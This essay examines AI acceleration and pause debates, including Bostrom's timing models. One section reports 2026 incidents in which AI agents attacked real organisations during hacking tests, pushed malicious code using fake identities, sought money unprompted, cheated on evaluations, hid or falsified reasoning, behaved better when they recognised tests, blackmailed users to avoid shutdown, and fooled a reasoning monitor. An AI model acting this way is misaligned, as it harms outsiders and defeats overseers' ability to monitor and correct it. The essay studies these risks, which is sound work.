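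Bentham's Bulldog thinks democratic participation may be valuable only because it leads to good decisions. If so, Teslo's objection is much weaker once AIs make better decisions than people. But people often want to make their own choices even when someone else would choose more wisely. Adults don't usually let a wiser relative pick their job or spouse, for example. The comparison is inexact because public decisions also affect other people, but it suggests that control over one's own life has some value in itself.

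The dispute reached AI companies' leaders in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that executives at other companies were criticising a view common inside Anthropic, that people should give up some decision-making to superintelligent AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted humans to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he also opposed giving up self-determination or legitimate government for efficiency or security. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Altman and Meta's Alexandr Wang have also warned against handing over or losing human control.

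Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that Amodei's writing and other Anthropic leaders' statements are evidence against the disavowal. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the disavowal consistent with Amodei's other public statements, but says that AI companies have no good plan for keeping people in control. He thinks not building superintelligence is the only alternative to a handover that is neither worse nor unstable. If he is right, people who value self-government have a reason to oppose building even a kind superintelligence.

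## Loss of control over AI and the accelerationist replies

The main objection to acceleration is that people may not get to choose which AI takes over, although those who propose a handover assume they will. Developers could build a system far more capable than themselves before anyone knows how to make it safe. The future would then depend on whatever goals the system happened to have, which nobody would have chosen, and even someone who wanted machines to succeed humans might find the result worthless.

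### What it means to be in control

Most discussions of loss of control are about whether people can restrain an AI system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from what people want, and defines control as the ability to set goals that one could plausibly attain and then achieve them reliably. The goals can't be things that would happen anyway, so humanity isn't in control of the sunrise. Influence over the outside world isn't enough for control, because a farmer who has a great harvest but can't cook will still go hungry.

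On this account control has four requirements, and AI can undermine each of them:

- People have to be able to set goals and change them. An army that relies on AI recommendations about when to use force may end up with a strategy that no officer chose.
- They need a working control loop, in which they observe what is happening, decide what to do, act, and then look again. AI can distort what people see, for example by selecting their news, and people who let AI decide for them may get worse at deciding.
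- They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. Courts can lose control of their work if AI produces fake evidence faster than judges can check it.
- The parts of an organisation have to pursue compatible goals. An Air Canada chatbot gave discounts that company policy did not allow.

In the courts example, people lose control without any AI gaining it. Control also comes in degrees, and Chin and colleagues recommend asking who has lost it and at what level. A company can lose control of one agent for an afternoon without its country losing any control. This is a good answer to the claim that humanity was never in control and so has nothing to lose. People have been able to remove governments and close factories, even though nobody has ever controlled the whole of history.

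The broad definition has the drawback of covering both a chatbot offering a discount by mistake and the end of human rule, when the first is very weak evidence that the second is coming. The dispute over acceleration is mainly about losses of control that people could not recover from, and there are two main accounts of how those might happen.

### How unintended goals could lead an AI to take power

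The older account begins with a single very capable system:

1. Developers train it by rewarding behaviour they can measure, which is never exactly what they want. It learns a goal that earned high rewards in training but differs from the one they had in mind.
2. It becomes good at planning and can pursue this goal for weeks or months without help.
3. It works out that some things are useful for almost any goal, such as money, computing power, and not being shut down or retrained.
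4. While people can still stop it, open disobedience would be self-defeating, so it behaves well.
5. Once people can no longer stop it, it has no more reason to behave well.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out the third step in 2008, and Nick Bostrom later named it instrumental convergence. A toy calculation shows why this step is plausible. Suppose a system could bring about any of ten final outcomes, one of which is its own immediate shutdown. If we gave it a goal by ranking the outcomes at random, shutdown would come first one time in ten, and the other nine times the system would have a reason to keep running. With a thousand possible outcomes, it would have that reason 999 times in a thousand.

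Developers don't choose goals at random, so the calculation doesn't show that real systems will resist shutdown. Developers can reward a model for accepting shutdown, and a model whose goal is limited to its current task may have no use for long-term power. The argument therefore depends on how reliably training can give a system the limits its developers intend.

An AI would not need to be malicious to harm people. Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin* quotes Stephen Hawking, who compared such an AI to an engineer who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric plant.

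Guillaume Verdon doubts that today's models have any such tendency. In a July 2026 interview for Steve Hsu's podcast *Manifold*, he said that they have little or no interest in their own survival. He compared them to the man without a memory in the film *Memento*, because they start up, read some notes, do a bit of work and shut down. He thinks that people who fear them are imagining greedy, suspicious humans.

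He is right that no model evolved among predators, but the third step requires only a task that shutdown would interrupt, not a survival instinct. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments from the previous year in which models from several companies would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. The scenarios were invented, and the models may have treated them as fiction.

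Verdon's reassurance that AIs lack an interest in survival also fits badly with his own theory. He told Hsu that every system tends to maximise its persistence, and that this is why systems become more complex. If so, AIs that run for long enough should acquire that interest. He accepted that this might happen, and argued that people who want to unplug the machines would then provoke the conflict they fear.

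### How institutions could stop serving people

The second account does not require any AI to have a hidden goal. Jan Kulveit and colleagues described it in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). In their description of the end state, which Chin and colleagues quote, humans are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes."

Kulveit and colleagues start by arguing that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, sue and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need them. A firm can't run without workers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If enough of them strike, emigrate or refuse orders, those in charge have to give way.

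AI could gradually reduce how much firms and governments need people. A firm replaces some of its staff because its competitors have done so, and a ministry does the same because the software is faster and makes fewer mistakes. People keep their legal rights for now, but they have less to bargain with. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to pay for schools, and one with an army of machines no longer depends on soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

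When people lose control in one area, it becomes harder for them to resist losing it in another. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on lobbying. If AI also writes most of what voters read and watch, voters may not ask for the laws that would protect them. Each step could be legal, and many people might welcome it.

People could get richer throughout this process. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while the share of income going to ordinary people falls from 60% to 12%. Their income doubles, but their share of economic power falls by four-fifths. If their share fell to 3% instead, their income would halve. By then they might have too little influence to do anything about it.

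Governments that live on oil revenue give some idea of what to expect. Several have allowed their citizens little say for decades, partly because they don't depend on taxing them. Norway is an encouraging exception. It was a stable democracy before it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it invests the proceeds for the whole population. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government doesn't need its citizens' money, at least while it still needs people to staff it.

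This account resembles Hendrycks's argument about competition, but it doesn't depend on the AIs becoming selfish. People could lose control even if each system did exactly what its owner wanted, so solving the technical side of alignment would block the first route but not the second. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring how much influence people have lost, limiting AI's influence, and strengthening human influence.

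Gradual disempowerment has much less direct evidence behind it than misbehaving models do, partly because it would take years to show up in statistics. It is also hard to know when people would object. Voters have often forced governments to protect jobs, and they might do so again while they still have the power.

### What AI models did in 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. Each AI agent had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that they occurred in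 nine of the model's 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions, in one of its 35 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left. Verdon's point about memory is weaker if agents can leave notes for each other.

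The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the filters that normally block hacking. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. But agents sometimes broke the rules even when they had everything they needed.

AISI's researchers then repeated the exercise in simulation to find out why. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. So a model can correctly answer that an action would harm people and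 still take that action, and tests that only ask questions will miss this.

In September 2026, Anthropic examined incidents involving its own models. During hacking exercises built by an outside partner, four Claude models got into real organisations' systems after a mistake left the models connected to the internet. In one incident, Mythos 5 looked for money to pay for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. This is a small example of the third step in the older account, since the model sought resources that were useful for its task but that nobody had mentioned.

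These incidents are good evidence that current training doesn't reliably give models the limits their makers intend, but they aren't evidence of secret long-term plans. Anthropic found that its models never pursued anything beyond the assigned exercise and made no attempt to evade oversight. A much stronger system could do far more damage if it were equally reckless, but nobody can work out how likely such recklessness is from a few dozen runs of Mythos 5.

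Other collections of cases have similar limits. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and 25 of these involved both overstepping and deception. The list shows that such incidents happen outside a single laboratory, but it can't show how often, because nobody knows how many runs had no incident.

Standard tests give a better idea of how widespread such behaviour is. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. According to CyberScoop, a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability. The researchers blamed training methods instead. Fewer than half of the models admitted that breaking the rules was wrong when users challenged them.

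A low rate of cheating would be harder to interpret in a stronger model, because the model might be honest or might recognise tests and cheat only when it was not being monitored.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) is the only one of these sources that covers systems stronger than the public ones, and it is also the hardest to check. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said both companies have far more powerful models that have been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some of these models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them. According to the article, many employees no longer think the models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be solved, and others want training to stop.

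This is worth taking seriously because these people are close to the work. But they are anonymous, and the most worried employees may be the most willing to talk to a journalist. Mills doesn't give failure rates or describe the tests, so outsiders can't tell whether "difficult to control" means something like the July incident or something much worse. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

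### Finding and fixing failures through use

Accelerationists can argue that these stories show that the current approach works, because people found the faults, published them and began to correct them. Nobody theorising in 2015 would have predicted that its own reasoning would lead a model to conclude that the internet was a simulation. On this view, developers learn to make AI safe by building it and watching what it does, as engineers did with boilers and aircraft.

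The evidence partly supports the accelerationists. When Anthropic rebuilt its most worrying incident as a test, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. More alignment training also reduced the faulty reasoning that had led Mythos 5 astray. If AISI's researchers are right that cheating comes from training methods, developers may be able to reduce it without making their models less capable.

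But 30% is still a lot, and the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic therefore doesn't know how they would behave if the surroundings were real. AISI ran into the same problem when it replayed the July exercise and found that newer Claude models attacked less often but also remarked more often that they were being tested (AISI, 2026). According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

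Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed how serious the problem was. One of its newer monitoring systems, which reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that nothing was real. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour. They gave the company a second safeguard, but only for models weak enough for the monitor to interpret.

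Testing is also a poor way to rule out rare disasters. A model that misbehaves in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million runs without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble real use. Even if the failure rate stays constant, the damage grows with use. Agents that cheat on 1% of tasks would cheat 10,000 times a day if people gave them a million tasks a day.

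People could still correct what went wrong in July because AISI was able to switch everything off within an hour. In the fourth step of the older account, a system gives no useful warning until nobody can stop it. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and that many existing safety methods would then stop working.

Even if learning from use is the best method, it gives developers a reason to study their current models for longer before they train stronger ones. Anthropic needed weeks to analyse the behaviour of models it had already finished, and still could not identify a single cause.

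### Whether fear of AI concentrates power

Verdon told Hsu that the greatest danger is a large gap in AI capabilities, because a company or country far ahead of the others could predict and dominate them. He thinks attempts to make AI safe will create this gap. He argues that a ban on building AI would have to cover the whole planet, down to every person with a computer in a basement, because any country that kept building would overtake those that had stopped. Whoever enforced the ban would then control the only powerful AI and could use it to manufacture consent for anything.

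He added that such an office would attract the wrong people. Even if its first occupants meant well, others would try to take it from them. Verdon wants open-source models, several competing laboratories, and eventually a personal AI that each person owns.

This is the best of the accelerationist replies, because it is also about people losing control over their future. It is also aimed at a real proposal. Mills reports that some people in the field want the most advanced models to stay inside the companies, which would sell outsiders access through products for science, business and other work. A few firms would then have abilities that no government or university could match. Keeping the models inside the companies would not make them safe either, as an Anthropic spokesperson pointed out.

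But this gap comes from building stronger models and keeping them. A halt in training would stop the leaders from getting further ahead and give others a chance to catch up. Fast progress can widen the gap between companies even if the followers' delay stays the same. If a laboratory is six months behind the leader, the leader's system is about 1.4 times as capable when capabilities double every year, and four times as capable when they double every three months. An accelerationist could reply that open models shorten the delay. But at the faster pace, open models would have to cut the delay from six months to six weeks to keep the leader's system only 1.4 times as capable.

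Spreading AI widely also helps only with some dangers. It protects people from a tyrant with a monopoly on AI, but not from a system that nobody can control, since a thousand owners of such systems would be no safer than one. Verdon replies that people can use better AI to defend themselves against misuse. That is plausible for software, where a defender can repair a flaw for everyone at once, but less so for an engineered disease, which could spread before anyone had made and distributed a vaccine. And if Kulveit and colleagues are right, competition among many firms drives gradual disempowerment.

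Verdon no longer opposes all central control. In the same interview he said that because little information can reach the top of a society, only simple instructions should come back down, such as a central bank's single interest rate. He thinks no existing proposal for regulating AI is of the right kind, and that for now no regulation is best. Yet a limit on the computing power used to train a single model would also be one number, and it would need inspectors just as banking does.

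The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), is suspicious of the people calling for restraint. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026), a response to Dario Amodei's September essay, he accepts that there are real risks and that companies are not being careful enough. But he thinks sincere worry has become mixed with "crass self-interest" and a kind of elitism, and that nobody's account of their own motives, including Amodei's, can be taken at face value.

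Amodei does have an interest in rules that suit Anthropic, which is a good reason not to let AI companies write or enforce the rules. But it doesn't show that the danger is unreal, since companies can also profit from fear of real dangers, as fire alarm makers do.

Goertzel also rejects the idea that the world is safe if the right people get AGI first. He thinks people, companies and nations become evil when one of their drives, such as self-protection or grandiosity, takes over. He says this usually happens when they struggle with one another over limited resources. If he is right, no laboratory can be trusted to stay good while it races the others, which is as much a reason to make the race less intense as to add competitors.

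### Whether stories of doom make themselves true

Verdon's most distinctive reply is that people who dwell on AI disaster help to bring it about. He calls this "hyperstition", a word from Nick Land's circle for an idea that makes itself real. He said on Hsu's podcast that people, like drivers, steer towards whatever they are looking at. He thinks researchers obsessed with dangerous viruses may create one, and a company that worries about hacking may train a model that is good at it. He also thinks that early warnings about very capable AI persuaded the leaders of AI companies that it would be one of the most useful products in the world.

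The last point has some historical support, since OpenAI and Anthropic were both founded by people who talked a lot about the dangers. But thinking about a danger also helps people avoid it. Pilots, for example, rehearse engine failures without making them more likely. AISI noticed the July incident because its security team was watching for unusual traffic. It says its mistake was not reconsidering the risk of internet access soon enough, so more worry would have helped in that case.

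A more specific version of the argument is that language models might learn what an AI is like from stories about machines that turn on their makers, and then imitate those machines. Their training data includes a century of such stories. The argument is plausible, and Cameron Tice and colleagues found some evidence for it in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). Models behaved worse when trained on extra text about badly behaved AI, and better when trained on extra text about well-behaved AI.

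If stories are part of the problem, developers can filter them out or add better ones, but they would need time to find out which works, and faster development doesn't help with this. Stories also don't explain much of what happened in 2026. Mythos 5 was trying too hard to finish an exercise that people had set it, not acting like a film villain who hates humans. And if a few novels can turn a model against people, its makers have very little control over its goals.

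### Why successionists have a reason to care about alignment

Someone who welcomes AI succession still has reason to worry about loss of control. Obsolete quotes a 2015 talk in which Richard Sutton imagined that everything fails and AI kills everyone, and asked whether it is "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". His point holds only if whatever killed everyone would be a worthwhile form of intelligent life. In the older account of loss of control, the AI's goal would be an accident of training, and could be as empty as making paperclips.

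Dan Faggella wants a successor that is conscious and keeps developing new powers. AI companies train models to do useful work and don't train for either trait. They can't reliably get a model to leave bystanders alone during an exercise, and that is a failure they can detect, whereas nobody can yet tell whether a model is conscious. A successionist who wants these traits should expect instilling them to be harder than preventing cheating, and so needs alignment research to get much further than it has.

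The second route is no more promising for them, because firms that replace people with whatever does each job most cheaply could bring about the society Bostrom describes, which is rich but has nobody conscious in it.

Some successionists dislike the word "alignment" because it suggests obedience. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who points out that control over others is not always good, as with slavery. A conscious AI might well deserve better than a lifetime of following orders. But a person can want an AI to have good values without wanting it to obey forever, and instilling good values also requires making a system turn out as its developers intend. Until developers know how to do that, they need to be able to correct the system when they get it wrong.

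This argument doesn't apply to people who, like Land, value growth whatever it is for. Verdon sometimes sounds like one of them. He told Hsu that the capture of free energy is a better measure of progress than happiness, and an uncontrolled AI that surrounded the Sun with solar panels would score very well on that measure. Yet when Hsu asked him about his nightmare, he described a single AI that managed the population like a parasite, and said he would rather die than let it happen. His reasons were that it would hold back progress and that "it's no way to live". The second reason has nothing to do with energy, and it gives him, too, a reason to care what kind of AI people build.

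## What a delay would cost and what risk would justify it

Someone can reject everything accelerationists say about evolution and still want AI quickly. People die every day of diseases that more capable AI might cure, so more people could die if AI is slowed. Marc Andreessen made this argument in his 2023 manifesto, where he called such deaths a form of murder. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes his claims that AI can save lives "if we let it" and that medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together.

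Fortune replied by asking whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine, and by raising the lives that AI might end. Most calls for a pause are aimed at the most powerful general-purpose models, so work on a program that predicts protein shapes could continue. But if only general-purpose AI can cure the worst diseases, a pause would delay the cures. "Murder" is still the wrong word for that delay, because a regulator who holds back a new drug for testing doesn't murder the patients who die in the meantime, even if the drug turns out to work.

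About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would prevent all these deaths from the day it arrived. A year's delay would then save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points. A one-year delay would be easily justified if it lowered the risk by 10 points, but a ten-year delay that lowered it by only one point would not be. The argument therefore depends on how much each year of delay would lower the risk.

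### The surgery comparison and the 97% figure

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) gives the most careful version of the argument. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die in surgery but will die without it. He rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because a person who declines to play roulette is safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book on superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds it.

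The paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. On this view, extinction is bad because it kills the people now alive, not because it prevents later generations from being born.

Bostrom's simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. A launch kills everyone with probability p, and otherwise gives people much longer lives. It raises average life expectancy if

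(1 − p) × life expectancy with superintelligence > life expectancy without it

Bostrom puts the average remaining life without superintelligence at 40 years, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age (a little over 30). For life with superintelligence he assumes that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. In rich countries about 0.07% of healthy people in their early twenties die each year. At that rate people would live for another 1/0.0007, or about 1,400, years on average. So

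p < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97

On these assumptions, launching superintelligence increases life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%. The threshold is that high mostly because of the assumed 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33%.

In a footnote, Bostrom says that p can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. A technology that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the survivors 1,400 years each would then narrowly pass the test, because 3% of 1,400 is 42. Almost everyone would call that an atrocity. Bostrom has told critics that the model shows only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. It leaves out how the gains and losses are shared.

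### How long to wait for safer AI

Waiting may make a launch safer, so Bostrom also asks when to launch. He assumes that 2.5% of people die each year before the launch, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 40 years, and that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed fraction each year.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers it by 5 percentage points. During that year 2.5% of people die, but half of them would have died in the launch anyway, so the wait is clearly worthwhile. After a little over nine years, the risk is 19%. Another year would lower it by only about 2 points, while 2.5% of people would die, four-fifths of whom would have survived a launch. The gain and the loss are now about equal, so in the model this is the best time to launch.

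In Bostrom's formula the best wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the initial risk, r is the rate at which the risk falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in brackets is 1 or less, the optimal delay in the model is zero.

With an initial risk of 50%, the formula gives a best wait of 8.8 years if the risk falls by 5% a year, 7.3 years if it falls by 20% a year, and 3.9 years if it halves each year. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the best wait is zero, because each year of waiting adds too little safety to justify the deaths that occur during it. Bostrom finds the longest waits where the initial risk is very high and safety research makes steady but slow progress. In most other cases the best wait is under ten years.

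He then changes what the extra years are worth. The table applies his formulas to the same example, a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year:

| How the model values future years | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Each year counts 3% less than the one before | 11.3 years | 15% |
| As in the row above, and life after launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
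| As in the row above, and extra years are worth less the more one has | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting lengthens the wait because most of the 1,400 years lie far in the future and so count for little. A better life after launch shortens the wait because people lose more by waiting. The last row uses an estimate from health economics that doubling the length of a life makes it only about 1.7 times as valuable, which makes people more reluctant to risk the life they have.

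These adjustments lengthen or shorten the wait by a few years. In every row, though, the launch happens while the chance that everyone will die is still at least 15%.

The assumed death rate makes these waits too short. If 2.5% of people died each year, about 200 million would die in the first year, more than three times the real number. Real deaths are concentrated in old age, so a population with 40 years left on average loses fewer people at first and more later. With the actual death rate, the wait in the first row would last until the risk was below 10%, which would take more than 15 years.

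### Reaching the capability quickly, then pausing

Bostrom separates the time until developers can build a superintelligence from any pause between then and full deployment. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after the system exists, when researchers could run it under tight restrictions, look for ways it fails, and use its own abilities in the research. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fairly rapid progress, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out.

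Suppose, with invented numbers, that a finished system has a 30% chance of killing everyone, and that six months of work on it halves this to 15%. After that, each year of work removes only a tenth of the remaining risk. The first six months are well worth waiting for because they remove 15 percentage points of risk. Another year would remove only 1.5 points, which is less than a person's chance of dying from other causes during that year at Bostrom's assumed death rate, so the best pause is six months.

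Bostrom argues that developers should reach the capability quickly and then be ready to pause for some months, or perhaps a few years, before deploying it widely. He calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some of his scenarios, it is even better to speed up the earlier work, so that the most productive period for safety research comes sooner. He adds that the models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

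The strategy depends on people being able to study a finished system safely and learn the truth about it. The models that behaved better when they recognised a test are a reason to doubt that they can. Bostrom's model of safety testing assumes rather weak tests. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass four out of five of them, and he says that such tests could seldom distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They would help mainly by exposing the worst systems, and only if developers were willing to delay after a failure.

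Developers or governments would also need some way to stop at the right moment. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, calls creating one "building the brakes". In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he accepts that restraint would delay benefits to people now alive. But he argues that anyone who admits restraint might be necessary for survival, and still opposes it, in effect plans to die if it proves necessary. Bostrom's late pause needs brakes as much as an early one does, and people would have to build them before the dangerous system was ready.

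### Counting future generations

Bostrom reached a very different conclusion in an earlier paper, "Astronomical Waste" (2003), where he put preventing extinction ahead of speed. He argued that a civilisation spread across the stars could support an enormous number of happy lives, and that each year of delay in reaching that stage loses some of them. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay loses only a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it.

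If a good future would last a billion years and be about equally valuable throughout, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years, or 1% of that time. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians who count future people should prioritize safety over speed.

The two papers don't contradict each other, because they start from different views about whose interests count. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), for example, finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, but that selfish people who want to survive should accept a higher risk. Better safety techniques might then fail to make humanity safer if they persuaded such people to launch AGI earlier.

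Few people hold either view strictly. Most care chiefly about people now alive but also want humanity to continue, and even a modest concern for later generations would justify a much longer delay. In the basic example with a 50% initial risk, suppose that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for later generations. They could then wait nearly 20 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

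An accelerationist can object that AI is unlike an asteroid, because the machines that killed humanity might build a civilisation of their own. The cosmic future would then survive without humans, and we would only have to weigh the deaths of eight billion people against the lives AI could save. The objection works only if the machines' civilisation would be worth having, and an unconscious or paperclip-making civilisation would not be.

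### Consent and what people want

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the people who most influenced his views on AI, attacks Bostrom's new paper in *Full speed ahead!* (2026). He calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom argue for haste and then say he was only exploring one perspective. Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis and leave the other analysis for later.

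Bostrom has replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, and that philosophers often work out what follows from one view at a time. This is a reasonable defence of the calculations, and the paper's subtitle mentions "existing people". The conclusion repeats the surgery comparison without that qualification, and the defence is weaker there because a failed launch would leave nobody alive, whereas a patient who dies in surgery usually leaves behind a family and a society.

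Surgeons also need their patients' consent. Häggström complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent, although a launch would put everyone on Earth at risk. He accepts that requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban. He asks instead for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, which would still leave billions of people exposed to a risk they had refused.

Accelerationists can answer that people dying of cancer haven't agreed to a pause either. That is a real drawback of a pause and a good reason not to make one longer than necessary. But a pause leaves those patients with an illness they already have, while a launch would also endanger healthy people.

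Häggström also doubts that people want what the model assumes. He guesses, without citing a survey, that the average person would not accept a 95% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in order to live to 1,000, or a 20% chance, or even 1%.

Bostrom tries to allow for caution by treating each extra year of life as worth less than the one before. Even with that adjustment, his simplest model, which has no discounting, implies that people should accept a risk of death of up to 93% in exchange for 1,400 years. He acknowledges that few people would flip a coin between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. A person who would also refuse a coin flip between 1,400 years and immediate death is far more cautious than his adjustment allows. The adjustment is based on an estimate from research on lives of ordinary length, and there is little reason to expect that estimate to hold for lives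 of 1,400 years.

### Old and young people

The best time to launch also depends on a person's age. In the basic example, someone who expects to live another 10 years should wait only about four months, while someone who expects another 60 should wait nearly 13 years. A real 20-year-old, who is very unlikely to die in the next decade, has reason to wait even longer. Any single launch date would therefore either expose the young to more danger for the sake of the old or let old people die waiting so that the young are safer.

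Many people believe that society should give extra weight to those who are worst off, and Bostrom thinks this favours an earlier launch. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose from a failed launch, and many won't live long enough to benefit from a later launch. He accepts that grandparents may prefer to wait for their grandchildren's sake, but expects this to roughly cancel out, because younger people also want their parents and grandparents to live.

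Bostrom rejects the view that the young should come first because a person who reaches 70 has already had a full life, though he concedes that this view would make the best wait significantly longer. He thinks extra years seem unappealing at 80 mainly because they tend to bring illness and loneliness, which successful AI might cure. Even now, many old people value the time they have. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

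That is good evidence that old people want to live, but it doesn't show that they would risk everyone else's life to do so. Giving priority to the worst off is also an odd reason to take a gamble that might kill them. A poor 25-year-old may have an unhappy life now and still have 50 years to lose.

### Whether the extra years would come

The paper's most dramatic results require superintelligence to keep nearly everyone healthy for centuries. A safe launch would not guarantee this. New treatments might be expensive, or governments might keep them for their own citizens. Suppose that only a tenth of humanity got the full 1,400 years and everyone else still had 40, so that nine people in ten risked their lives without gaining any years. The average would still be 176 years, and the highest tolerable risk would fall only from 97% to 77%.

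A safe launch could also leave people worse off. If a small group controlled the AI and no longer needed anyone else, it might mistreat the rest of humanity for a very long time. Bostrom's basic models leave this out, because their only bad outcome is death. He does rate the quality of life after a launch separately, but in his examples it is never lower than today's.

Medicine might also improve without superintelligence, which would make a delay less harmful. Bostrom agrees, and gives the example of a treatment that everyone expected to slow age-related decline by 90% within five years. Most people could then wait 50 years for much safer AI with less risk of dying than they now face in ten. He thinks such a breakthrough is more likely if superintelligence is still several decades away, since new treatments need long clinical trials and then time to reach the whole world.

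But a superintelligence's treatments might need trials and factories too, and the models assume that death rates drop as soon as a launch succeeds. Bostrom also models death rates falling before the launch, but he doesn't estimate how likely that is. His main results therefore assume that medicine will make no great progress against ageing without superintelligence. An accelerationist can fairly say that medicine has made little so far. Still, specialised AI for biology could make such progress more likely, and governments could fund it generously while holding back the most dangerous general systems.

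### Whether a pause would become permanent

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could do harm. It might come too early and discredit a later one, move the work to less careful countries, or exempt the armed forces and so turn AI towards weapons. It might also never end. He suggests that the people in charge of launching AI may never be very old or very sick, and so may always have reason to put the launch off, much as a swimmer at the edge of cold water keeps deciding to jump in a minute later.

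An earlier essay, *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, mentions the bans on human cloning and on editing genes that children would inherit, and says it is unclear whether governments will ever lift them. These precedents are less worrying than they look, because demand for better AI is much stronger than demand for either of those technologies.

wolajacy (2026) makes a newer argument, about money, in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, posted on LessWrong on 30 November. The argument is that AI advances because chips get better and investors spend more. Chips improve gradually over decades, but investment depends on momentum and the mood of the markets. If a pause broke that momentum, it would be hard to restore, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a long period with little funding. wolajacy concludes that never developing superintelligence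 would be worse than even a moderate risk of extinction, and that people may never have a better chance to build it.

A pause would probably reduce investment, because companies are paying for data centres in the expectation of stronger models. But they could still sell the models they already had. Better chips would also make an AI winter cheaper to end the longer it lasted. If the cost of computing halved every two and a half years, a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost about $600 million after a decade.

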